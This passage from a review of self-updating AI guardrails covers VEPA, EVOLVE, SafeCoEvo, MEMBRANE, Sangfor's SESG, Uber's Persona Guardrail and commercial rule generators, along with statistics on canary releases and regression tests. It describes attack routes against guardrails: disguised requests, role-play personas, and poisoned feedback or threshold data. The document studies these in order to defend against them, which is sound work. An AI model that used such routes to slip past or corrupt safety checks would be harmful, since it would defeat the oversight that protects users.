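The experiments used the same threshold for rules that allow and rules that refuse, but an operator can set them separately, which makes sense if misses are worse than false blocks. If an operator using the 95% quantile tolerates a 10% error rate in rules that refuse but only 1% in rules that allow, a refusing rule would need 28 supporting cases and an allowing rule 298. For a long time, most new rules would be refusals, so this one reasonable-looking setting would cause the guardrail's policy to drift.

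### How VEPA performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three benchmarks containing a total of 3,293 recorded examples of agent behaviour. VEPA started with no rules. In each round, it applied its current rules to a batch of new events, then received labels for half of them. Any update to the rules applied only to later batches.

On a stream that mixed the three benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 of 0.86 after ten rounds (the average of its F1 for allowing and its F1 for refusing). LiSA and AGrail, two guardrails that store their lessons as text for a model to interpret, scored 0.80 and 0.78. This comparison covers only the events that VEPA's active rules decided, which may favor VEPA, but it also did best on the whole stream when a language model handled the remaining events. Even with feedback on only one event in 20, VEPA scored 0.79, ahead of every rival. Of the examples that all the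 methods had originally decided correctly, VEPA got 3.8% wrong after its updates, while the others got 6.6% to 12.7% wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested which checks mattered by removing or simplifying one at a time. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier, by 0.04 with a simpler search that kept only the latest candidate, and by 0.03 without the activation test. The last figure probably understates how much the activation test improves accuracy, because the comparison counted undecided events as errors. Removing the test lets every verified rule act, so fewer events go undecided, and that gain would offset some of the extra wrong decisions.

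The main scores suggest that the activation test was too easy to pass. Every active rule had an estimated median error rate of 5% or less. But with roughly equal numbers of events to allow and refuse, an F1 of 0.86 implies that the rules got about one in seven new events wrong. On ATBench, the benchmark with the lowest score, it was about one in four. The reuse of old evidence is a likely cause, though parser errors may have contributed. An operator who approved the rules because a dashboard showed "5%" would have greatly underestimated how often they were wrong.

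Nguyen and colleagues also flipped 10% of the labels at random. VEPA still came first, with 0.81 against 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA, and they conclude that it is more robust to noisy feedback. However, VEPA's score fell by 0.05 compared with clean labels, while LiSA's fell by 0.04 and AGrail's by only 0.01. If one label in ten is wrong, even a perfect rule is contradicted in 10% of its cases, which is twice the threshold, and the longer the rule runs, the more likely VEPA is to deactivate it. Before choosing a threshold, an operator would therefore need people to find out roughly how often the labels are wrong.

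VEPA guarantees that the same typed event always gets the same decision and that no two active rules contradict each other, but these guarantees apply only after the parser has filled in the form. If the parser records an external recipient as internal, the rule against sending confidential data outside the company does not fire. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the parser can make mistakes and that attackers may be able to mislead it. The form is also fixed, so VEPA can learn about a new attack only if it appears as a combination of existing fields and values. Otherwise, somebody has to extend the form. The guarantees also don't cover the fallback, which still handled between 11% and 20% of events by the final round, depending on the benchmark.

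Labels may also be harder to get in practice. A benchmark has a label for every event, whatever the guardrail decides. In real use, an action the guardrail refuses never happens, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm. If most users don't complain about false blocks, few labels may contradict a rule that wrongly refuses actions. All of VEPA's results come from recorded sessions, whereas Sangfor's acceptance gate decides on updates that customers receive.

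### Flawed guardrail code and its auditor

VEPA's rule language is so limited that a rule can do little besides match a condition, whereas program code can do almost anything, including harm. For example, a guardrail tool meant to prevent leaks could expose passwords by copying them into a log file.

EVOLVE, the system that Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, writes its guardrail tools as Python functions. A function receives the user's request and the agent's planned action, and returns "true" if it detects a risk. The system merges new functions with similar ones in a growing library. Yang and colleagues told the model to avoid ten common types of security flaw, such as letting an attacker inject commands or storing sensitive information as plain text. Over 20% of the tools still had these flaws, rising to 50% with GPT-4o on tasks involving smart devices.

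EVOLVE therefore has an auditor, which looks for the same ten types of flaw, repairs what it finds and checks again. The system discards a tool after three failed repairs. On programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, auditing cut the share of flawed tools from 44.78% to 8.20%. On finance tasks with GPT-4o, the share fell from 15.89% to 1.87%.

A language model produced these figures. The auditor is also a language model, and in each experiment it is the same model that wrote the tools, given different instructions. If the model tends to overlook some kind of flaw, it may write that flaw into a tool, pass it in the audit and leave it out of the final count, and the results will look excellent despite the flaw.

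Yang and colleagues checked for this. Four security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE inspected 360 tools from before the repairs and 360 from after, without knowing the model's verdicts:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed according to the model | 89 | 25 |
| Flawed according to the researchers | 86 | 26 |
| Flawed tools that the model missed | 12 | 6 |

The improvement is therefore real, at least for these ten types of flaw. Overall agreement between the model and the researchers was 90.8% to 97.5%, depending on the sample, but these figures overstate how well the model detects flaws, because most tools had none. The model missed 14% of the flawed tools before repair and 23% afterward. Still, if EVOLVE discards the 25 repaired tools that the model continued to flag, only six of the remaining 335 are flawed, or just under 2%, and a human reviewer with many tools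 to check might not do better.

The researchers used the same list of ten flaws as the model, so their check did not cover faults outside it. For example, Yang and colleagues print a tool that stops an agent from emailing health data unless the description of the action contains a word such as "encrypt" or "secure". The first version could leak sensitive information into a log. The repaired version fixes that but still accepts the word as proof that the email is protected. It also appears to introduce a regression. The old pattern recognised "encrypted" because it contains "encrypt". As printed, the new one matches only the whole word "encrypt", so it would block an email whose description said "encrypted" and contained none of the other approved words. A security audit can miss a regression like this because it makes the tool block emails it should allow.

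In a separate check, Yang and colleagues compared the model with human experts on 450 cases that included final decisions about whether an agent's action was safe. Agreement was lower, between 80% and 83%. Yang and colleagues did not test EVOLVE without its auditor, so the experiments don't show whether auditing makes the guardrail's own decisions more accurate.

### Limits on what the updating model may change

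Another way to contain a bad update is to limit what updates can change. In SafeCoEvo, Cheng and colleagues let the model that revises an agent's safeguards edit only the contents of five kinds of file: the agent's general instructions, its memory of past lessons, its written procedures, its lessons about permissions, and the policy for interpreting warnings from a separate classifier. The model may not add a new kind of file or alter the running code, the tools, the models or the program that scores the results. It can write only to a single folder, which holds its proposals.

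Within those limits, some changes need more evidence than others. One verified outcome can justify a new memory, but a new procedure requires the same pattern of failure in at least three separate tasks. The policy on warnings should change least often, and never because of one false alarm. Every proposal has to name the evidence for it, the harmless cases it might affect, and a standard for judging later whether it worked. That is more information than many human-written changes include, and it would be very useful to a reviewer.

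However, the record's accuracy depends on the model that fills it in. The automatic validator checks the structure of a proposal but does not replay past tasks, so it cannot verify that the named risks are the real ones. The requirement for three tasks is in the updating model's instructions, and EVOLVE's model often failed to follow its own clear instructions to avoid ten types of flaw. Restricted write access is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

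A structural check cannot establish whether a lesson is sound, as one of the published lessons shows. A user reported power cuts in the northern part of a city and asked an agent to deal with them quickly. The agent sent a maintenance team to "Sector 1" and tried to restore power there, although it had noted that nothing identified Sector 1 as the northern part. From this case, the updating model produced the lesson that agents should not make changes to critical infrastructure while such an ambiguity remains. An engineer might agree about switching the power back on but disagree about the maintenance team, because sending it to the wrong district would lose some time, while holding it back would do nothing for people without electricity.

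Results on new tasks were mixed, which an overall rate would not show. Cheng and colleagues froze the revised files and tested them on 300 tasks outside the training stream. On the 200 tasks involving a deliberate attack, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% with the original files to zero. On the 100 testing other kinds of harm, they rose from 17% to 23%, and the agent completed fewer tasks. The overall rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 19% to about 8%, so an acceptance gate based only on that rate would have approved the update. The increase of six tasks in 100 could be due to chance, but it would at least have given a reviewer who saw the two groups separately a reason to question the update.

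SafeCoEvo also retrains the classifier's weights from accumulated experience, which reduced unsafe outcomes on the main stream of tasks from 18.0% to 14.0%. On 200 validation tasks, the best version came from the 13th pass through the training data. Later versions were worse, which again showed up on the held-out tasks but not in the training measurements. On two other benchmarks, the retrained classifier found more of the unsafe examples but also wrongly flagged slightly more of the safe ones. On ATBench, the share of safe examples that it recognised fell from 89.6% to 88.4%. A gate that compares each version only with the one before might accept twenty such small drops, which together would matter.

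### Corrupted feedback

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much false feedback damages a guardrail that stores its lessons in a written memory. Each entry describes a kind of request to block and similar but harmless requests to allow. A conventional program rejects entries that have the wrong format, duplicate existing ones or exceed the memory's capacity, but it doesn't check whether an entry is true.

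When 20% of the feedback was corrupt, the share of harmful requests that got through barely changed, from 2.1% to 2.5%. The share of harmless requests blocked rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. It reached 32.1% in the worst case that Choi and colleagues studied, though the guardrail was still hard to get past. A supplier that watched only for successful attacks would have missed this problem.

Giving much less weight to entries that nobody had vetted brought false blocks back to 10.8%. With the lower weight, the guardrail never retrieved the corrupt entries when it looked for relevant lessons. This is an impressive recovery, but it left unvetted entries with almost no effect. If an operator treated every machine-written entry as unvetted, useful new lessons would presumably also have little effect until someone approved them, so the weighting would in practice bring back human sign-off.

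Learning from honest feedback can also increase false blocks. Choi and colleagues ran 12 tests in which the memory kept learning during a type of attack that was new to it. F1 improved clearly in 11 of them, but false blocks also rose in 11. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful tasks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while false blocks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Many operators would accept that trade-off during an attack, but they might not want to keep it a month later, and nothing in the learning process prompts anyone to review it.

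### Whether a good record gives a rule authority

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers on agents that modify themselves, object that usefulness is not permission for wider use. Better tests would not answer this objection. The survey distinguishes permission to store something from authority to let it influence later decisions. For example, a company may keep a customer's email without treating it as an instruction. Chen and colleagues also point out that passing a check shows only that an update meets the requirements built into that check, which may omit some of what users need.

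Suppose the gambling rule from the bank's complaint blocks any conversation about betting, and 28 labelled requests support it while none contradict it. If all 28 came from the bank, the rule may be right for the bank. But the supplier's other customers might include a charity that helps people with gambling addictions, and the same rule would block the people the charity exists to help. The supplier has correct statistics about the bank's requests but has applied them to every customer.

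The best argument for VEPA's approach is that storing a rule does not give it authority. A stored rule has no influence until evidence supports it, applies only to events that meet its exact condition, and loses its authority when evidence contradicts it. If the model rewrites a rule, the old version's record does not carry over to the new one. Human sign-off often has none of these properties. A rule that a reviewer has approved can stay in force for years because nobody is responsible for looking at it again. People also choose VEPA's vocabulary, prior and thresholds, so they have authorised the procedure even if they never see a particular rule.

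This reply is strong on whether a rule is usually right about a certain kind of event, since labels can settle that even after release, but it is weaker on who the rule should apply to. VEPA could handle the charity if the typed event had a field for the customer, because the supplier could then require each rule to list the customers whose evidence supports it. But VEPA cannot add the field itself, so a person has to realise that the bank and the charity need different rules, preferably before contradictions start to come from the charity's clients.

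Withdrawing a rule's authority also doesn't undo what happened while the rule was active. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing the consequences of a bad update, as opposed to blocking the next one. The supplier can usually undo a false block the next day, but later evidence against a rule cannot recover a confidential file that the rule let an agent send. An operator could therefore reasonably let many narrow blocking rules take effect on evidence alone, but require human sign-off before adding a rule that allows irreversible actions or deleting one that prevents them.

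## A guardrail updated by machine in production

Sangfor has been releasing machine-written guardrail updates to paying customers since April 2026. Its system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), writes training data, retrains the guardrail and tests the result. In the first two months, SESG closed 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor faced. Ming and colleagues published scores after each of six updates, in enough detail to work out some of the errors behind them. The case is good evidence that machine-written safety rules can work in a real product, but much weaker evidence that they can work without approval, because Sangfor's staff still do more than the term "self-evolving" suggests.

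### From 30 examples to a new classifier

A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat. Some threats are new disguises for familiar requests, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese or hiding a romance scam in a system of equations. Staff hear about these from customers, research papers and security forums, or find them in their own attack exercises. Other threats are subjects the guardrail was not trained on, such as gambling, and staff mostly hear about these from customers. SESG also searches live traffic for them by measuring how far each conversation is from the ten most similar examples in the training data. When at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

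For each confirmed threat, staff supply at least 30 examples and a written description of where the boundary lies. For gambling, the boundary is whether a text advances gambling. Asking which betting system is more scientific for a dice game counts as harmful, but discussing gambling as a social problem does not. This work takes about two hours. At that point, a person has approved the examples and the boundary description, which are more specific than a topic but are not yet a rule.

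Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. If the disguise is new, SESG works out how it is made and applies it to ordinary requests from a pool of over 100,000. If the subject is new, SESG imitates the staff's examples and adds harmless requests on the same subject.

Next, SESG checks the format and label of each example. It checks the labels using instructions based on the staff's description, because a model asked only whether a text is harmful tends to flag both a betting guide and a warning against gambling, or neither.

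The current classifier then judges each surviving example eight times. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps every hard example and some easy ones. For every 100 hard examples with a given label, "harmful" or "harmless", it keeps up to 50 easy ones if the classifier already handles that label well, and up to 25 if it doesn't.

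These proportions strongly affect users, though few reviewers would think to ask about them. The totals that Ming and colleagues report for the gambling round imply 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. With the proportions as designed, the new classifier wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless requests in the test, compared with 8.0% when the researchers swapped the 25 and the 50.

Finally, SESG trains a new classifier from the original base model, using the examples it has kept from every round. A bad round therefore leaves nothing behind in the next version, which makes rollback simple. But retraining may change any of the classifier's decisions, including ones unrelated to the new threat.

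### What the gate lets through

SESG's acceptance gate uses F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90 | Generate new training data |
| F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and no earlier threat loses more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Repair the classifier with further training |

The repair stage uses reinforcement learning and penalises misses more heavily than false blocks. The repaired classifier has to pass the same test, and a person takes over after a second failure.

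A classifier can reach the passing score of 95 while wrongly blocking many harmless requests. The gambling test set contains 357 harmful requests and 399 harmless ones. A classifier that caught every harmful request could wrongly block 37 of the harmless ones, or 9%, and still pass. The test set for role-play attacks, in which the user tells the model to adopt a persona, has about twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones. On that set, such a classifier could wrongly block 132 of 643 harmless requests, or one in five, and still pass.

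The versions SESG actually produced were much better than this. On the gambling set, the new version missed four harmful requests and wrongly blocked six harmless ones, compared with 205 and 71 for the guardrail Sangfor had deployed in March. But a much worse version could have passed the gate.

### How much time SESG saved

Staff spend two hours on the evidence, and SESG then takes about five hours to generate the examples, three to check and rebalance them, and six to train the classifier, for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six published rounds also needed repair, which adds eight hours. When staff labelled examples and retrained by hand until the scores were good enough, each threat took 40 to 90 hours. Closing 14 threats in two months is about twice the old rate.

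The fifteenth threat was an attack in a low-resource language, one with relatively little text for models to learn from. The models that write SESG's training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. SESG failed twice and handed the threat to the security staff. The gate was useful here because without it, customers would have received a guardrail that only appeared to cover the attack.

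Sign-off can add little time to an update, so the time saved by automation is not a strong argument against it. Machines account for 14 of the 16 hours, and most of the saving comes from no longer labelling examples by hand. If a reviewer spent an hour reading the new version's mistakes before release, the round would take 17 hours. The delay would be much longer if the update had to wait for a committee that meets once a week, but most of that delay would come from the committee's timetable.

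Delaying a guardrail update also harms people, including users who make harmless requests. On the role-play test set, the March guardrail wrongly blocked about 430 of the 643 harmless requests. The version trained on role-play wrongly blocked only 11, and the number of harmful requests it missed hardly changed. Almost all the benefit of that round came from letting people use role-play again.

However, the rates on these test sets don't apply to ordinary customer traffic. Ming and colleagues built the sets partly from harmless traffic that the guardrail had wrongly flagged, so difficult cases are over-represented. The 14 closed threats mean that 14 updates passed these tests. Ming and colleagues don't report a false-block rate for live traffic after an update or a count of customer complaints.

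### Side effects outside the gate

Ming and colleagues also tracked six general safety benchmarks, but these do not appear in the gate's formula. The table gives F1 before any updates, on either side of the gambling update (the fourth), and after the sixth:

| Benchmark | March guardrail | Before gambling update | After gambling update | After sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.29 | 87.37 | 87.08 | 88.46 |
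| Aegis 2.0 | 86.52 | 86.96 | 86.48 | 86.60 |
| XSTest | 79.74 | 83.08 | 83.70 | 82.68 |
| OpenAIM | 77.00 | 77.75 | 73.76 | 76.76 |
| CHi-S | 88.54 | 89.21 | 92.43 | 91.55 |
| S-Eval | 93.72 | 92.95 | 94.94 | 94.70 |

The overall result is reassuring, since five of the six scores ended higher than they began and the sixth, OpenAIM, ended only 0.24 points lower. But the gambling update cut the OpenAIM score by almost four points, and the score mostly recovered one update later. Adding OpenAIM to the formula would not have stopped the release, because the gate allows losses of up to five points. F1 also doesn't show whether the guardrail was missing more harm or blocking more harmless text, which a reviewer would want to know before deciding whether the loss was acceptable.

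A larger side effect is hidden in another set of scores. To check that SESG's gains were not limited to Sangfor's own traffic, Ming and colleagues reproduced 500 classical-Chinese attacks from a published method. All 500 are harmful, so each F1 score corresponds to a definite number of misses:

| Version | F1 | Misses out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| After third update | 97.33 | 26 |
| After fourth update (gambling) | 94.63 | 51 |
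| After fifth update (role-play) | 93.05 | 65 |

Over two rounds, the number of these attacks that the guardrail missed rose from 26 to 65. F1 fell by less than three points in each round, but the losses added up, and the sixth update recovered only about a point. On Sangfor's own classical-Chinese test set, F1 stayed above 95 throughout, so the gate had no basis for rejecting the updates. A person who saw the rise in misses would at least have asked why.

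The repair stage also had a side effect on a threat that SESG had not yet been updated to handle. In the role-play round, repair raised the scores for role-play and all four earlier threats. But on requests disguised as mathematics, the target of the next round, F1 was 73.19 without repair and 68.67 with it. A gate cannot include a test for a threat that nobody has identified, though broad benchmarks may catch some of this damage. A human reviewer would probably have missed it as well.

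### What Sangfor's staff still do

Ming and colleagues could have let SESG start rounds by itself but kept human confirmation. They argue that this step keeps the evidence clean and makes the system hard to poison. Without it, an attacker might send dozens of similar harmless requests, get SESG to treat them as a new threat and so train the guardrail to block other people. By contrast, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a research system that looks for newly published jailbreak material on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and adds it to its knowledge bases without human intervention. That may be fine for an experiment, but in a product, anyone who could get a misleading dataset into the search results might influence the rules.

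People also notice threats that automatic detectors overlook. The researchers compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when incoming requests look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two kinds of ordinary-looking text: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and dangerous safety advice, such as turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak.

Confirming a threat can also be a political decision. Sangfor's ten harm categories reflect content requirements where the guardrail operates, and include subverting state power and damaging the country's international standing. A classifier can score 99 on claims about territory whether or not a company ought to block them. SESG's tests measure how well the guardrail applies the boundary staff have set, so a guardrail with a badly chosen boundary could pass them all.

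It is less clear how much control people have over the release of an update. Ming and colleagues describe people as only confirming threats and taking over failed cases, but they also write that the pace of updates now depends on how quickly threats surface and "clear release review". They do not explain who does this review, what the reviewer sees or whether anyone has ever refused an update. The steps described above take up all of the 16 hours, which leaves no time for a review, so customers may wait longer than that for an update.

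Sangfor's record does not prove that a company can safely release updates without approving them first. Somebody may have read the test results for all 14 updates and stopped the worst ones, or the review may have been a formality.

### Uber's guardrail, where every activation needs a reviewer

Uber has published a process in which the human review is much easier to see. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails that keep each of the company's customer-facing agents to its own job. A ride-booking assistant, for example, should not give medical advice. The safety rule is a readable list of allowed and blocked kinds of request, and a language model applies it.

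A program groups the guardrail's mistakes and suggests changes to the list, but it can write only to a new draft. It cannot change the labels or the rules in use, or approve its own suggestions. The draft has to meet fixed standards on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of live traffic. An independent person then reviews it. After approval, it runs in shadow mode and in a limited release before it takes full effect, and operators can restore the previous version if something goes wrong. The system records the policy version behind every decision, so when a customer complains about one, Uber can find out which rules were in force at the time.

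Pal and colleagues also limit how many examples any source can contribute, so that no single source dominates the evidence. They keep variants of an attack out of the test data if the program has used other variants of it to propose a change. A stronger model classifies unlabelled traffic without access to the guardrail's decision. People then settle the cases where the two disagree and check a sample of those where they agree. This is a sensible way to get labels outside a benchmark, although it requires staff.

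One of their experiments illustrates why a reviewer should see more than F1. On a benchmark of requests to four kinds of agent, they added a list of forbidden requests to a refined list of allowed ones:

| | Allowed list only | Both lists |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Messages wrongly let through | 4.7% | 2.0% |

A gate like Sangfor's would accept the second version because F1 is still 95, down less than a point, even though false blocks have more than doubled. A bank might welcome that trade-off, but a taxi-booking company might not. Pal and colleagues preferred the allowed list alone.

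In production, Uber's guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should stop. These figures are more useful than Sangfor's for judging how a guardrail affects customers. But Uber doesn't report how long each update takes, so readers can't tell how much time the reviews require. It also doesn't report how often reviewers reject a draft that has passed the tests, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the reviews add anything to the tests.

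### Commercial tools that write guardrail rules

Several companies now sell tools that turn the results of simulated attacks into guardrail rules. According to the tools' manuals, the customer generally still has to apply the rules, although the advertising emphasises automation. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming*, for example, describes recommended guardrail settings for each risk its tests find.

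SPLX's policy generator produces a draft, although *Introducing Policy Generator* (2025) advertises it as a way to go from knowing the risks to governing them "automatically". According to SPLX's *Policy Generator*, customers can use the tool to update an existing policy or create a new one, and it keeps a history of the policies it has generated. SPLX's *Zscaler AI Guard* describes a version for another company's guardrail, in which a user has to click "Import" and finish the configuration before the rules take effect. The record has fields for who generated the policy and who imported it. This comes close to sign-off, but it doesn't show that the people named read the rules.

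The testing company Promptfoo, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring, has a similar product. An older edition of Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* advertised a guardrail that "updates automatically", although the instructions told customers to click a button and review the new policies. The current edition makes clear that customers start each regeneration themselves.

Regeneration replaces the machine-written policies and keeps the ones people wrote. If a customer deletes a machine-written policy because it blocks harmless requests, the same policy can return at the next update, so someone has to remember that it was rejected. Promptfoo also merges overlapping policies automatically. If a guardrail misses an attack, Promptfoo advises customers to check whether a broader policy has absorbed the relevant rule.

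AWS has the most informative review screen of these products. Its tool checks a chatbot's answers against a policy written in formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that works out how to change the policy so that it passes the customer's tests. In one example, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for parental leave. The policy wrongly accepts this answer because no rule excludes part-time staff. The tool tries out changes and then presents its proposal.

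AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the customer sees each changed rule and the result of every saved test before and after the change, and can then accept or discard the proposal. The customer can therefore see individual regressions on those tests that a single F1 score would hide. Because the tool has adjusted the policy to pass these same tests, passing all of them does not rule out overfitting. AWS offers a separate report on how faithfully the rules represent the customer's source document and recommends comparing the scores before and after a change.

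An accepted change goes into a draft. According to AWS's *UpdateAutomatedReasoningPolicy*, the update command works only on drafts, and AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* tells customers to create a fixed guardrail version for production. AWS insists that the customer approves every change, but it also publishes the command that commits a proposal, so a customer could presumably write a short script that accepts every proposal as soon as it arrives. The software makes human approval easy, but whether anyone reads the changes depends on the customer.

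## Statistics: what tests and canary releases can detect

A company that releases machine-written rules without sign-off relies on measurements to reveal the bad ones. Whether they do depends on how many requests the new rule has handled, how common the error is, and whether anybody knows the right decision for each request. The calculations below use one invented guardrail, and every number in this table is an assumption:

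| | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 a day |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 a day (0.1%) |
| Misses | 100 a day (10% of harmful requests) |
| False blocks | 5,000 a day (0.5% of harmless requests) |
| Canary release | 1% of traffic, or 10,000 requests a day |

Harmful requests are so rare here that the calculations for false blocks treat all traffic as harmless.

### How long a canary release takes

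Suppose an update raises the false-block rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, which would mean 1,000 more false blocks a day after full release. The supplier compares n requests under the old version with n under the new one. Even two equally good versions would show slightly different rates by chance. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the typical size of the chance variation, called the standard error, is:

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

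A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed difference is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If nothing has changed, this happens one time in 20. But a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would trigger the alarm only about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of an alarm, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

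n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For this update, n = 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.005964) / 0.001², or about 86,000 requests for each version. A 1% canary takes nearly nine days to collect that many. If the supplier compares the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of an equal share, the control group adds almost no chance variation, so five days is enough. The difference is squared in the formula, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as long.

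Engineers rarely wait nine days before looking at the results. If they run the test every evening and stop at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to nearly 20%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a Netflix method that avoids this problem. Its alarm threshold accounts for continuous monitoring, so a program can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method helps most with large faults, which show up early.

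The automatic count also includes every block, right or wrong. A rule meant to block more will raise the count even if it works perfectly, so somebody has to read some of the blocked requests to judge whether the added blocks are correct.

### Small groups disappear in the average

The gambling rule from the bank's complaint might mostly harm one small group, such as people who want to block gambling payments on their own cards. Suppose this group sends 0.1% of all requests, or 1,000 a day, and the new rule wrongly blocks a fifth of those requests. The overall false-block rate then rises only from 0.50% to 0.52%. Detecting that increase takes about 2 million requests for each version by the formula above, or about 200 days of a 1% canary. Using all the other traffic as the control group shortens this to about 100 days.

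Complaints would not help much either. If 1% of wrongly blocked users complain, the supplier receives 50 complaints a day before the update and 52 a day after its full release.

The problem is much easier to detect if the supplier measures the group separately. The group's false-block rate rises from 0.5% to about 20%, and the same formula requires only about 35 requests per version. The group sends ten requests a day in the canary, so the supplier would detect the problem within four days. If the supplier monitors 100 groups, it should expect about five false alarms at the 5% level. Correcting for this with a stricter level of 0.05% for each group raises the requirement to about 80 requests, or eight days.

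Differences this large do occur. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test but 26.05% of those in a much harder test. A guardrail with those rates could look fine to most users and be nearly useless to a research chemist. But the difference shows up only if someone thinks to measure chemists separately, and the supplier in the gambling example might never think to do the same for people who want to block their own payments.

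Shadow mode can reveal the problem without anyone guessing which group is affected. Both versions judge the same requests, so the supplier can set aside the 5,000 false blocks a day that they share and check only the decisions that differ. If the new gambling rule blocks all 100 requests that were being missed and otherwise affects only this group, it adds 300 blocks a day, of which 200 are wrong. A person who reads ten of these at random is almost certain to notice the problem. A retrained classifier is harder to check because it may also change thousands of unrelated decisions. If the 200 wrong blocks are among 5,000 changed decisions, a reader must sample about 75 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and may take that one for an isolated mistake.

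*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. Its offline test included only four harmless cases, and the monitor passed all of them. On its first production run, in shadow mode, a rule that treated repeated text as a warning sign flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The error would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it the same day, before the monitor could enforce anything.

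### Gains and losses behind one score

Comparing decisions one by one matters in offline tests too, because a higher total can hide many negative flips, the cases that only the old version got right. Sheng and Lu compared two successive versions of the Qwen model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The new version scored 2.1 percentage points higher, a net gain of 63 answers. But it got 29.3% of the questions the old version had answered correctly wrong, 365 in all. It must therefore have correctly answered about 428 questions that the old version got wrong.

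These questions were hard for both versions, and the old version probably got some of the lost answers right by luck. On school mathematics problems, the same update lost only 2.6% of the old version's correct answers. Sheng and Lu studied general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their rates don't apply to guardrails. A guardrail that already handles most cases well should have fewer losses.

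If we could predict which cases an update will break, a person could check them or the old version could handle them. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output probabilities, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, the better warning sign caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one case, because the old model also gets some answers wrong that the new one would have got right.

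Some test answers change even when the model has not. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same Llama model twice with the same settings, and 1.3% of its scores changed. Running it on different hardware or with different software changed up to 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors caused these changes, because they sometimes lead a model to a different answer. If a guardrail's model behaves like this, a gate that rejects any update with a regression might reject even the current version.

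Researchers at Amazon recommend a paired test that uses only the cases where the two versions disagree. Let b be the number of cases only the old version gets right and c the number only the new one gets right. If the versions are equally good, these cases should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses, so a b much larger than c is evidence that the new version is worse. With typical figures for language models, a test that ignored the pairing would need about five times as many examples to reach the same certainty.

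With this test, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points on about 20,000 examples. Their formula implies that a test of that size would detect such a drop only about two times in three, so passing the test does not rule out a drop. They also suggest saving money by removing examples that are unlikely to change. In their trial, this cut one test set almost in half but also removed 11% to 14% of the changes. This method suits guardrails poorly, because a supplier would particularly want to know about a new error on a request that every earlier version handled correctly.

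A guardrail can also get worse when nobody has changed it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activity of the main AI model. A probe scores each request and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. They kept the probe and the threshold fixed while replacing the main model with a newer version. In the worst case, false blocks rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

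AUROC, a common quality measure, is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. If an update raises every score equally, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless requests now cross the threshold. A check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-block rate had at least doubled or halved. A canary release would have revealed the worst case after about 55 requests, so this regression went undetected only because the test measured ranking instead of the false-block rate.

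Shire and Kim propose keeping the harmless requests that originally set the threshold and scoring them again after each update. This needs no new labels, and a check based on it flagged 91.8% of the damaging changes. But the stored requests need protection, because when an attacker replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful ones and the supplier used them to reset the threshold, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

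*Alteron* (2026) describes another test that needs few labels. The test alters a text in ways that should not affect a classifier's decision, then checks whether the decision changes more often in the new version of the classifier than in the old one. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of the regressions were in versions that performed better overall. For a guardrail, the alteration could be a spelling mistake or more polite wording.

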